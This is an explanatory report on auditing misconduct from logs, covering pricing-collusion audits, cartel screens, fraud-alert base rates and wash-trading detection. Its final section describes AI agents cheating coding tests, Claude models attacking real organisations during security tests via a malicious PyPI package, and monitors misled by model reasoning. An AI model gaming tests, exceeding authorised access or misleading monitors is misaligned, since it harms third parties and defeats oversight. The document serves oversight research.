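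An auditor can test whether a log of bids is consistent with competition by checking whether a firm would have earned more by bidding higher. Suppose a firm wins 200 contracts of equal size and would have lost only one of them by bidding 2% higher. The higher bids would have raised its revenue by about 1.5%, since 199 × 1.02 ≈ 203, and left it with one fewer job to do. A competing firm would not have bid so low. For the log to be consistent with competition, the higher bids would have to lose the firm at least four of the 200 contracts. The auditor must assume that the firm's costs are not negative, but does not need to estimate them or know what the firms knew about each other.

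The argument assumes that winning one contract does not change a firm's later costs and that firms' expectations are right on average. The auditor must also select auctions by criteria the bidder could have known before bidding, such as region or type of work. A sample like SEBI's would break this condition because officials selected days by how profitable they turned out to be.

Lowering bids by 2% would also have been attractive, because it would have more than quadrupled the number of wins in both datasets. The cut would have raised profits unless margins were very thin, so the auditor has to assume something about margins before counting its apparent advantage as evidence.

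Other evidence suggests that the test often detects real cartels. Japan's competition authority accused four groups of firms in the national data of rigging bids. In three groups, the gap in the bids disappeared after the investigation began. Firms in the fourth group at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for a while. The pattern was also much stronger among bids above 90% of the government's maximum price than among those below 80%. Chassang and colleagues nevertheless say that failing the test does not necessarily mean that firms colluded.

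A screen that competitive firms can fail may help sustain a cartel, as well as accuse innocent firms. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a regulator that investigates an industry whenever the winning bid jumps or drops sharply, a common way to look for cartels. Suppose firms that are too impatient to sustain a cartel without the regulator all start by bidding the maximum. If one firm undercuts the rest, the others retaliate, the winning bid collapses, and the regulator investigates every firm. Each firm therefore keeps bidding the maximum to avoid an investigation.

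Ortner and colleagues therefore recommend *safe tests*. A competitive firm passes a safe test with a probability that approaches one as the data grow, regardless of its costs or what the other firms do. A firm that wants to leave a cartel can then compete without fear of failing. A regulator can still use a cruder screen first, as long as it investigates only the firms that also fail a safe test.

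### What a pass or a fail establishes

The two approaches treat missing information in opposite ways. In the regret audit, the seller has to show that it competes, so a short log or a lack of price variation counts against it. The safe screen passes a bidder unless the data contradict competition.

Passing the regret audit shows, with high probability, that at some cost in the permitted range the seller would have gained little by systematically replacing its prices. Passing the bidding screen shows less, because it may only mean that there were too few auctions to detect a problem.

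When a seller fails the regret audit, either its regret was high at every permitted cost or its data were not good enough. High regret may come from collusion or from a badly designed algorithm. Hartline and colleagues see little harm in failing sellers with bad algorithms, since good ones are readily available. That is reasonable for a rule about which software sellers may use, but much less reasonable for an accusation of price-fixing. Failing a bidding screen is stronger evidence against a firm, because a shortage of data cannot easily cause a failure. But it still shows only that some bids were not the most profitable at the time.

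Neither kind of failure proves an agreement, which American courts now generally require before they find price-fixing illegal. When the US Justice Department sued the rental-software company RealPage in 2024, it alleged that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. Regret can be high without any communication, because the calculation holds rivals' prices fixed. A seller that keeps its price at $10 because it expects rivals to match any cut may be acting sensibly and lawfully, but would have high regret. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. The audit would in effect impose that rule on software, so regulators would probably need new law to enforce it.

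### Which data the auditor needs

For the regret audit, the seller must supply the price it charged in each round, the amount it sold and the probability it gave to each price. False probabilities could hide regret. If the seller in the table claimed to have picked $8 with probability 0.2, the auditor would estimate only 250 sales at that price and conclude that $10 was the better choice. Here the auditor could notice that $8 came up in only 10% of rounds, but false claims are harder to catch when the probabilities keep changing. Hartline and colleagues suggest that sellers use cryptography to commit to the probabilities in advance.

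An outside auditor who collects prices from a shop's website could not run this audit, mainly because they would not have sales data. They would have to assume how customers respond to prices, and the result would depend on that assumption. They could estimate the probabilities by counting how often each price appears within a short period, which works if the software changes its behaviour slowly. Hartline and colleagues prove that the audit remains valid in that case, but they have no test for whether the software does change slowly. A marketplace that hosts the sellers would have both prices and sales.

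Public auctions are an exception. All the bids in the Japanese auctions became public afterwards, so anyone can check whether a firm would still have won with a different bid. An outside auditor can therefore run the bidding screen without the firms' help.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) proposes a test for a regulator that has the algorithm's strategy but no information about demand or competitive prices. The test treats the strategy as a network, and three measures of the network's shape had correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with a standard index of collusive profit. These measures are useful clues, but the regulator must first obtain the policy, which the other tests don't require.

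### Harmful conduct that passes

A seller can pass the regret audit by consistently acting as though its costs were higher than they are, or by ignoring information that would lead it to charge less. Hartline and colleagues accept this because regulators already face the same problem with human sellers. A regulator can reduce the problem by investigating costs and narrowing the permitted range. Xu and colleagues warn that agents built on the same language model may bid alike without communicating. This can reduce what an auctioneer receives, even though each agent's bids look competitive when an auditor examines them separately.

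Ortner and colleagues also prove that when a regulator uses safe tests, any cartel that survives adjusts its bids so that it almost always passes. The gaps in the Japanese bids may be such an adjustment, since regulators often look for bids that are suspiciously close together, and a cartel that avoids close bids would leave a gap. Ortner and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and note that the gaps could also be explained by someone coordinating the bids on the cartel's behalf.

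Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) provide more direct evidence in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*. They identified 242 Japanese construction firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition, then wrote to a random subset, explaining the test and telling each firm it had failed. The test relied on near-ties between bids. If firms compete, the winner of a near-tie is close to random, so narrow winners and narrow losers should look alike. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) had shown that near-ties help to distinguish cartels from competing firms with different costs.

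Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) report in a later version that the test was less able to reject competition for firms after they received letters. However, they found no significant change in the level of bids, and a larger share of bids exceeded the government's maximum price and so could not win. Firms that narrowly won also tended to have a smaller backlog of work than firms that narrowly lost, as they would if the firms were taking turns. The firms seem to have changed how their bids looked while continuing to collude.

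A cartel that knows how a screen works can adapt its bids to pass, so regulators have good reason to keep the details private. But the cartel may have to give up some profit to pass. In one of Ortner and colleagues' examples, two firms with identical costs would ideally both bid the maximum every time. To pass a test for close bids, they must let the winning bid fall below the maximum in some auctions. If the firms are only just patient enough to sustain the cartel, the lost profit makes it collapse.

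## Fraud detection and the problem of false alarms

The tests for pricing and bidding need no labelled examples of misconduct. Banks, insurers and online shops rely on such examples to catch fraud, and take most of them from their own past investigations. Fraud is also rare among their millions of customers, so even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms.

### How alerts become labels

Monitoring software checks each transaction or account against fixed rules and raises an alert for each match. It often also assigns an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the transaction or account is. A rule might flag every transfer of $10,000 or more. Unit21, which sells such software, describes another rule that flags transfers just below that limit, such as those over $9,700, to catch people who split their payments to stay under it.

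Investigators then review some of the alerts. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a cycle in which investigators label the cases a model ranks highest, the firm retrains the model on those labels, and the new model selects the next cases for review. Cases that nobody reviews are usually labeled innocent in the training data.

Suppose 1,000 of a bank's million accounts are fraudulent. Of these, 600 make sudden large transfers and 400 make many small ones. The bank's rules catch all of the 600 and none of the 400. After investigators confirm the 600, the training data contain 600 accounts labeled fraudulent and 999,400 labeled innocent. By these labels the rules catch all the fraud, but they actually catch 60% of it. If a better model flagged some of the other 400, the bank would count those alerts as errors and might well reject the model.

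*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of insurance claims, describes the trade-off this creates. Investigating the most suspicious claims makes the best use of what the insurer already knows, but the insurer learns little about new types of fraud. Random checks help, though they are expensive when fraud is rare. If the bank checked 10,000 unflagged accounts at random, it would expect to find about four of the 400 it had missed. It could conclude from four cases only that between about 100 and 1,000 remained.

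Labels can also wrongly mark honest customers as fraudsters. When a shop automatically blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the customer was honest. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes an experiment that labelled as fraud every case that earlier models had flagged, then trained later models on those labels. Measured against those labels, the system appeared to flag 5% of innocent cases, but the true rate was much higher.

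### The share of alerts that are correct

Let *b* be the base rate of fraud, *d* the detection rate (the share of fraudulent accounts that the test flags) and *f* the false positive rate (the share of innocent accounts that it flags). Among *N* accounts, the test produces *N·b·d* true alerts and *N·*(1 − *b*)*·f* false ones. Therefore

share of alerts that are correct = *b·d* / [*b·d* + (1 − *b*)*·f*]

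Suppose 0.1% of a million accounts are fraudulent, and a test flags 99% of those and 1% of the innocent accounts:

| | Fraudulent | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 alerts, or 9%, are correct. A flag is 99 times as likely for a fraudulent account as for an innocent one. Multiplying the prior odds of fraud, 1 to 999, by this likelihood ratio gives odds of about 1 to 10.

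Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of alerts that are correct from 9% to 50%, while catching the last ten fraudulent accounts would barely change it. The base rate matters just as much. With the original test, half of all alerts would be correct if 1% of accounts were fraudulent, but only 1% would be correct if 0.01% were. INFORMS (2025), a society for operations research, warns money-laundering investigators not to neglect base rates. However, if a bank estimates the base rate from its own labels, errors in the labels will affect the estimate. The bank with 400 undetected cases would estimate 0.06% instead of 0.1%.

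The term "false positive rate" is also confusing because the monitoring industry often uses it for the share of *alerts* that are wrong. Unit21, for example, calculates a rate of 90% when nine out of ten flagged transactions are innocent. The test in the table has a false positive rate of 91% by that definition, although it clears 99% of innocent customers.

### Adding a second signal

Suppose the bank gives each flagged account a second test, which looks for devices that log in to many accounts. This test also flags 99% of fraudulent accounts and 1% of innocent ones. If the two tests err independently, both flag about 980 fraudulent accounts and 100 innocent ones. The share of correct alerts rises from 9% to 91%, and the number of missed cases only doubles, from 10 to 20.

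The improvement is much smaller if both tests make mistakes about the same customers. A small business, for example, might make unusual payments and have several staff who share a computer. If half of the 9,990 innocent accounts also fail the login test, 4,995 false alerts remain and only 16% of alerts are correct. An investigator who assumed independence would still calculate that 91% are correct. The bank could estimate the true percentage by fully investigating a random sample of the accounts that failed both tests.

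### Alert quality in money-laundering control

American banks must generally file a suspicious activity report when they identify a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The software company Napier AI cites a case from GAO's work in which a large community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 of them and filed nine reports, about one for every 780 alerts.

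Larger banks filed reports more often. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 industry study by the Bank Policy Institute, examined the cost and usefulness of banks' controls. According to American Action Forum's summary, participants reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. American Banker adds that the survey covered 19 major banks and that law enforcement followed up on only 4% of the reports.

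Neither source shows how many alerts were correct. A report records a bank's suspicion, and several alerts may lead to the same report. Banks may also report customers they barely suspect. In testimony to Congress, Baer (2017) said compliance officers have strong incentives to file "defensive" reports, which protect them if a customer later turns out to be a criminal. But a report that the police ignore may still describe a real crime.

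Banks seldom find out which of their reports were useful. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found that the Treasury and some law enforcement agencies measured results, such as how many reports led to investigations, but did not consistently share them. According to another GAO report, quoted by MeriTalk, law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether banks' reports are useful. A model trained on a bank's past reports therefore learns to predict what the bank's staff would report, rather than who is laundering money.

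People in the industry often claim that 90% to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false, but the original source of the figure is unclear. Furst (2017), in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, attributes it to a report by the accounting firm PwC but doesn't give the report's title. Sudan, in *Solving the billion dollar banking problem*, gives 95% and cites Global Investigations Review, a legal journal. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University, repeats the range second-hand. The Bank Policy Institute's similar figure, about 96 alerts in 100 not matched by a report, measures something different. The tests aren't necessarily poor even if the 95% figure is right, because the test in the table does almost as badly by that measure.

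### Wash trading and hidden owners

*Wash trading* means buying and selling without taking a real position, usually to make a market look busier than it is. In the simplest case, one person controls accounts A and B, sells shares from A to B, and then sells them back. The trades add to the market's volume but leave both accounts with the same holdings as before. In a network diagram with accounts as points and trades as arrows, the trades form a closed loop.

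In *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, Victor and Weintraud (2021) searched for sets of trades that leave every participant's position unchanged. But two strangers can also trade back and forth, and market makers routinely buy and sell the same asset within seconds. As with spoofing, the log lacks the decisive fact, which for wash trading is usually who owns the accounts.

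An auditor can conclude little from a log that doesn't even identify the accounts. In September 2026, users of the social network X accused the American exchange Kalshi of wash trading in its ether perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of the cryptocurrency ether and never expire. The Defiant's *One Size Dominates Kalshi's ETH Perp Volume* (2026) examined 120,000 trades from the exchange's public feed. Nearly half of them, making up 63% of the dollar value, were the same size. As Pluang (2026) noted, the feed can't confirm wash trading because it doesn't identify traders.

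Kalshi (2026) replied that the trades were between a market maker and hundreds of separate traders. Kalshi pays market makers a flat fee to keep orders of at least a certain size open, which could also explain the repeated size. It pointed out that the traders consistently gained and the market maker consistently lost, and took this as a sign of genuine trading. That argument is weak by itself, because one owner can lose money in one account and gain it in another. The involvement of hundreds of separate traders would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot check that the traders are separate.

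### The Columbia study of Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market that runs on a public blockchain. Its users buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. The record of each trade includes the addresses of both blockchain accounts, called *wallets*, but not who owns them. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses these records to estimate how much of the trading was fake.

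Polymarket users had the means and a motive for wash trading. During the study period, the exchange charged no trading fees and did not check identities, so one person could open thousands of wallets. Many users expected Polymarket to issue its own cryptocurrency and give some to active traders.

Sirolly and colleagues assume that wash traders usually close their positions and trade mostly with other wallets that do the same. Their algorithm first gives each wallet a score between 0 and 1. The score is the share of the wallet's volume that comes from markets where it closed a position at least once, meaning that its holding fell to 0.5% or less of its previous peak. The algorithm then repeatedly updates the scores:

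new score of *i* = ½ · (starting score of *i*) + ½ · Σⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ · (current score of *j*)

Here *b*ᵢⱼ is the share of wallet *i*'s volume that it traded with wallet *j*. The scores settled after 12 rounds.

Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other start with a score of 1 and keep it. A market maker that always closes its positions also starts at 1, but its customers start at 0 if they all buy and hold. If those customers trade with nobody else, the market maker's score settles at 2/3 and theirs at 1/3.

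Finally, for each market, the algorithm chooses the threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 at which the high-scoring wallets trade least with everyone else. It then flags every trade in which both wallets' scores reach that threshold. If, at every threshold, more than 10% of the high-scoring wallets' volume involves other wallets, it flags nothing in that market.

This method can find wash trading that begins or ends with outsiders, which a search for closed loops cannot. In one market, a wallet bought 95 shares from other traders, and the shares then passed through a chain of 985 trades among 16 wallets. The last wallet sold them back to the market.

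### How much trading the algorithm flagged

The revised study covers 29 billion shares traded between November 2022 and October 2025. The algorithm flagged 24.2% of them. The flagged share of weekly trading peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% in mid-2025 and returned to about 20% in early October. The algorithm flagged 45% of trading in sports markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets.

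These percentages are based on the number of shares traded. A share can cost as little as a tenth of a cent, so the percentages don't show how much money was involved. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, traders exchanged 326.5 million shares for $2.6 million. The algorithm flagged 98.5% of that volume.

The analysis flagged nothing in the three largest markets, which were on whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 US election, whether Kamala Harris would win it, and whether Trump would be inaugurated. No threshold separated the high-scoring wallets well enough from the rest. Fortune (2024) had reported that the research firm Chaos Labs put wash trading at about a third of volume in the presidential market. Counting the three markets as free of wash trading because nothing was flagged may make the overall estimate too low.

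*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) uses a simpler rule and finds a much smaller figure. It counts only immediate round trips and trades with the same wallet on both sides, and its median across 600 Polymarket markets is 0.97%. The two results are compatible because Polymarket has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023, and because Sirolly and colleagues found flagged trades in fewer than 10% of markets, so the typical market had none by their method.

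### How the researchers checked it

Nobody has a list of Polymarket's true wash trades, so Sirolly and colleagues looked for evidence of common ownership that the algorithm had not used, mainly direct transfers of money between wallets. They found a network of 1,028 wallets and traced its money to a single wallet called "fengchu". The network had traded 792 million shares and lost $511 overall. The algorithm flagged 99.9% of the trading within the network.

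They also assembled 18 groups of suspicious wallets, using transfers, similar names and trading patterns. In 15 of these groups, the algorithm flagged at least 86% of the internal trading. A further check used separate detectors for four specific patterns:

| Pattern | Share of its volume that the main algorithm flagged |
|---|---|
| Two wallets open and close positions with each other within three minutes | 64% |
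| Three wallets complete a triangle within three minutes | 12% |
| Wallets pass shares along a chain | 85% |
| Wallets trade similar amounts within a larger group | 95% |

The poor result for triangles came mostly from one group of 890 wallets. Some of the group's triangles never closed, so some wallets started with a score of zero and lowered their partners' scores. Victor and Weintraud's closed-loop method flagged 72% of the group's trading, against 9% for the new algorithm. But over the whole exchange, the closed-loop method found only 26.5% of the volume that the new algorithm flagged.

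These checks mainly test whether the algorithm catches suspicious trading and are much less informative about how many honest traders it flags. Sirolly and colleagues' best evidence on false alarms is that, even at a low threshold of 0.8, the algorithm flagged almost nothing before June 2024, although people were already trading. But legitimate automated trading may have grown since then. The researchers also chose some of the algorithm's settings because those settings gave reasonable results on markets with obvious anomalies in their network diagrams, so those markets are not an independent test.

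Trading that looks pointless can also be genuine. Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026) relays a Wired report on trading in contracts whose outcomes were apparently already settled. Some sellers may have preferred 99.9 cents immediately to $1 later, and the buyers would have earned a small, fairly safe return.

False alarms matter less for the estimate of total wash trading than for individual accusations. The algorithm flagged most of the trades made by 14% of wallets, or about 180,000. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest wallets, that would be about 11,000 wallets. The estimate of the total would change little, but if every flagged wallet's owner were accused, about 6% of the accusations would be false. The actual false positive rate is unknown, and Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers stress that their results are estimates.

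### Linking accounts to one owner

Investigators who want to accuse a particular owner need stronger evidence that the same owner controls the accounts. *Account clustering* groups accounts by signs of common control, such as shared funding. *A Game of NFTs* (2022), a study of trading in digital collectibles, looked for groups of accounts that received money from the same source before trading or sent it to the same account afterwards. Shared funding appeared in 7,839 of the 12,413 cases it classed as wash trading.

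Wallets funded from the same source can have different owners. A large exchange sends money to thousands of unrelated customers, so investigators have to exclude such sources. A company that runs trading agents for many customers might also create its customers' wallets in batches and fund them from one account, which could make them look like one person's wallets.

Using several signals reduces false alarms only if they confirm each other. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), a study of joke cryptocurrencies, combined three signs of wash trading, but 75% of the cases it identified showed only one, trading without risk. Accepting any one of three signs increases false alarms. If each independently flagged 1% of innocent cases, together they would flag about 3%.

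Wash traders can also adapt to a known method. A Polymarket wallet called "monasa" repeatedly sold 12,000 shares to three other wallets and bought them back, but always kept at least 3,000. It traded with 1,811 wallets that had all opened within 18 minutes of each other, which strongly suggests a single operator. The algorithm flagged none of these trades because monasa never came close to emptying its position. The drop in flagged trading in mid-2025 may therefore mean that wash traders left Polymarket, or only that more of them had learned to keep some shares.

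## What reasoning records, experiments and verified logs add

The monasa wallet always kept at least 3,000 shares, but its trades do not show why. Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, so an auditor who can read it may learn the reason for an action. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent uploaded data to a public text-sharing site without permission. The agent already had the data and uploaded it only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. A log of its actions would show the unauthorized upload, which looks like a leak, but not the reason for it.

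### The same conduct judged twice

Researchers can measure how much the reasoning adds by having the same runs judged with and without it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI did this in March 2025 with a reasoning model in training. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it had learned to cheat in two general ways, by ending the program before the tests ran and by marking the tests as skipped. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether it had cheated. GPT-4o caught 60% of the cheating runs when it saw only the actions and final output, and 95% when it also saw the written reasoning. These were favourable cases, because the model often stated its plan outright.

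In December 2025 OpenAI published a broader evaluation of *monitorability*, or how well a judge can work out what an agent is doing from the material it can read. The score is the share of bad cases the judge catches multiplied by the share of good cases it clears, so a judge that flags everything scores zero. In some tests, the researchers added a hint to a question and the judge had to work out whether it had changed the answer. Again, judges that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that read only actions and final answers.

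Some judgements need much less access. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 2,183 runs by five models to try to predict, partway through a web task, whether an agent had gone wrong in a way it would not correct. One predictor used 31 simple measures of visible behaviour, such as repeated actions, loops and errors. A rival method used the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words, which an outsider often can't obtain.

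The researchers scored each method by how often it rated a failing moment as riskier than a sound one, so guessing would score 0.5. For GPT-5.2, both methods scored 0.74 on live websites, and the internal method did better on simulated ones, by 0.72 to 0.68. For the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, the method based on visible behaviour did better on both kinds of website. That method also used some features of the text the agent displayed, so it did not quite test actions alone. Still, an agent that is stuck tends to repeat itself, which a log will show, whereas a cheating agent may take many of the same steps as an honest one.

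### Claude's attacks during security tests

An agent's written reasoning is also its own account of its conduct, and it can be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and revised its explanation of the others.

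All four happened during *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 entered a security company's live database while taking a test. From the outside, this would have looked like an ordinary attack. The model used a disposable email address to register an account on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software, and published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The records of these events were enough to establish what happened and that nobody at the security company had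 authorised it, but they would not have shown that the attacker was Claude Mythos 5 taking a test.

The transcripts added the model's own account. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and when security scanners installed its package, it described them as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this account and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what it wrote.

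One reason for the change was a test with separate copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the copies each result that the original model had received during the attack, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. They classified 79% of the results as real. During the attack, the original model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the copies had to answer the question and the original's reasoning often didn't address it. But after 72% of its actions, the original did describe the results as part of the simulation.

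### Rerunning the attacks with different evidence

Anthropic also edited what the models had just seen at chosen points in the transcripts, then reran the models from those points. The table gives the share of reruns in which the model still acted against the real target or, for Mythos 5, outside its test environment.

| Model | What the researchers added | Still acted |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
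| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was simulated | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

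When there were signs of a real system, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. Its stated belief was therefore a poor guide to what it would do. The belief still mattered, because an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped the upload, although in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The results fit a rule such as "continue unless the target is certainly real", which is different from attacking only targets that the model believes are simulated.

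Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Its reasoning explicitly described the users as real, so more evidence that they were real made no difference, but signs that it lacked permission did. An auditor reading a log of either model's actions would see an unauthorised attack on a real organisation, but could not tell that the two models responded to different warnings.

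A single log can mislead, even about good behaviour. A third model, an unreleased research model, broke into an unrelated system, recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off only 5.5% of the time, although an auditor could reasonably have inferred from the log that it had a rule against harming real companies. The model would take about 180 actions on average to stop if each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance, but it might never stop if its decisions were strongly linked. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

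The reruns in these experiments started from transcripts in which the model was already pursuing its plan, and this affected the results. A reminder to stay within the task made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Other models graded most of the output, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

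### What stayed uncertain

Nobody has established whether Mythos 5 was sincere. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when asked in a private note and 13% otherwise. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into plain sentences. For 19% of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output indicated that they were real. That might reveal hidden doubt, but the tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. Even with the complete transcripts and the model itself, Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

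It is also unclear why newer models do better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about the improvement, which could come from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it suspects a test would leave the same log in any test they both recognise.

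The incidents also complicate OpenAI's finding that reasoning helps a judge, because it misled the monitor in one case and helped it in the other. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at risk. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. In the research model's incident, the monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and results. It caught the incident only because the model had noted the harm in its reasoning. An auditor with both kinds of record would do well to judge the actions first, then see whether the reasoning changes the verdict and why.

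### METR and the withheld examples

More access can also change an auditor's view of a company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers, from the AI evaluation group METR, read the company's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

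Readers of the public report could not have reached METR's view of the monitoring and cannot check it against the withheld examples, so they have to rely on the terms of METR's review. Anthropic could have redacted that review or vetoed its publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change any conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their work. They also describe the work as relatively lightweight, since they had only the internal report and not the underlying data.

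METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, with much wider access. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. It could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

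### Changing one thing in an agent's memory

Anthropic edited transcripts to change one input while holding the rest fixed, then compared the actions, as in a standard experiment. In an ordinary log, several inputs usually change together, so an auditor can't tell which of them affected the actions. An experimenter can separate their effects by choosing the inputs, much as Angluin's algorithm does to learn a machine's behaviour.

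*REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this logic to memory in agents that keep records of past results. Suppose an agent's first record shows a score of 0.9 for strategy A, its second shows 0.1 for B, and the agent then chooses A. It may be following the scores, favoring the name "A", or always picking the first record. The table shows how three changes separate these rules. Letters in the body of the table refer to the original strategies, even where a change renames them.

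| Change to the records | Follows scores | Prefers the name "A" | Picks the first record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | A |
| Swap the two scores | B | A | A |
| Swap the order, keeping each score with its strategy | A | A | B |
| Swap the names, in the records and the menu | A | B | A |

Language models may answer the same question differently each time, so a single changed decision proves little. Xu and colleagues therefore ask the model twice under each condition. They measure how often answers from different conditions disagree and subtract how often answers from the same condition disagree. If these rates are 60% and 20%, the change in the records accounts for 40 percentage points of the disagreement.

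The team first tested pairs of small trained systems whose workings it knew. In each pair, one system added up each strategy's scores and the other processed the records in sequence. The two systems made the same choices as each other, both with the original records and with no memory, so a standard test could not distinguish them. Reordering the records, with each score kept with its strategy, never changed the first system's choices, because a sum does not depend on order. Reordering changed 54% to 80% of the second system's choices across five pairs, although the team had trained both systems to do the same thing.

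The researchers then applied the method to GPT-6 Astra, which had to choose among four ways of collecting data for a classification task. Its decisions changed when they swapped the scores but not when they reordered intact records. The model was therefore responding to which score belonged to which method, at least on these histories, which the researchers had designed so that competing rules would predict different choices. In a longer planning task, false scores in the history also worsened the final results, even though the agent could take new measurements.

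An outside auditor would need the operator's help to use this method, because it requires rerunning the agent with an altered memory. The results also apply only to the relationships the auditor thinks to test. For example, an agent might ignore the order of its records but respond strongly to their dates, and none of the changes in the table would reveal that.

### Records that do not depend on the agent

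An experiment on a log is useful only if the log is accurate. Most harnesses record the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results, but the smallest unit in such a record is a single action. If an agent runs a script that reads a private key and sends it to another computer, the record may contain only the command that ran the script, and not the file or the destination.

AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated environment and records activity at the operating-system level. Its log covers every program started, file opened and computer contacted, including by scripts the agent launched. Bühler and colleagues used it on 77 tasks, with three models completing each task three times. They then looked at tasks where all three runs had passed the usual tests. In 18% of these cases the agent had done things unrelated to the task, in 7% it had read the files used to grade it, and in 17% it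 had not used the guidance developers supplied.

The security version of AgentSpy checks for forbidden actions, such as reading private keys. In the study, it detected four of the five kinds of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 harmless runs. These results are encouraging, but a test with a 5% false positive rate would also raise no false alarms in 50 runs about 8% of the time.

A complete record can still mislead if someone edits it later. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. The lowest lets anyone with access change an entry without leaving a trace. The next is an append-only log, which prevents deletion and reordering. Each entry in a *hash-chained* log includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. The highest level adds a digital signature, which lets outsiders verify the record without relying on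 the system that produced it. Speed is not a good reason to go without a tamper-evident record, since checking each action before it runs and writing the record added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds.

Even a signed log may leave out what the auditor needs. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell this sequence from an ordinary message or an attempt to get around the check.

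### Agent identifiers

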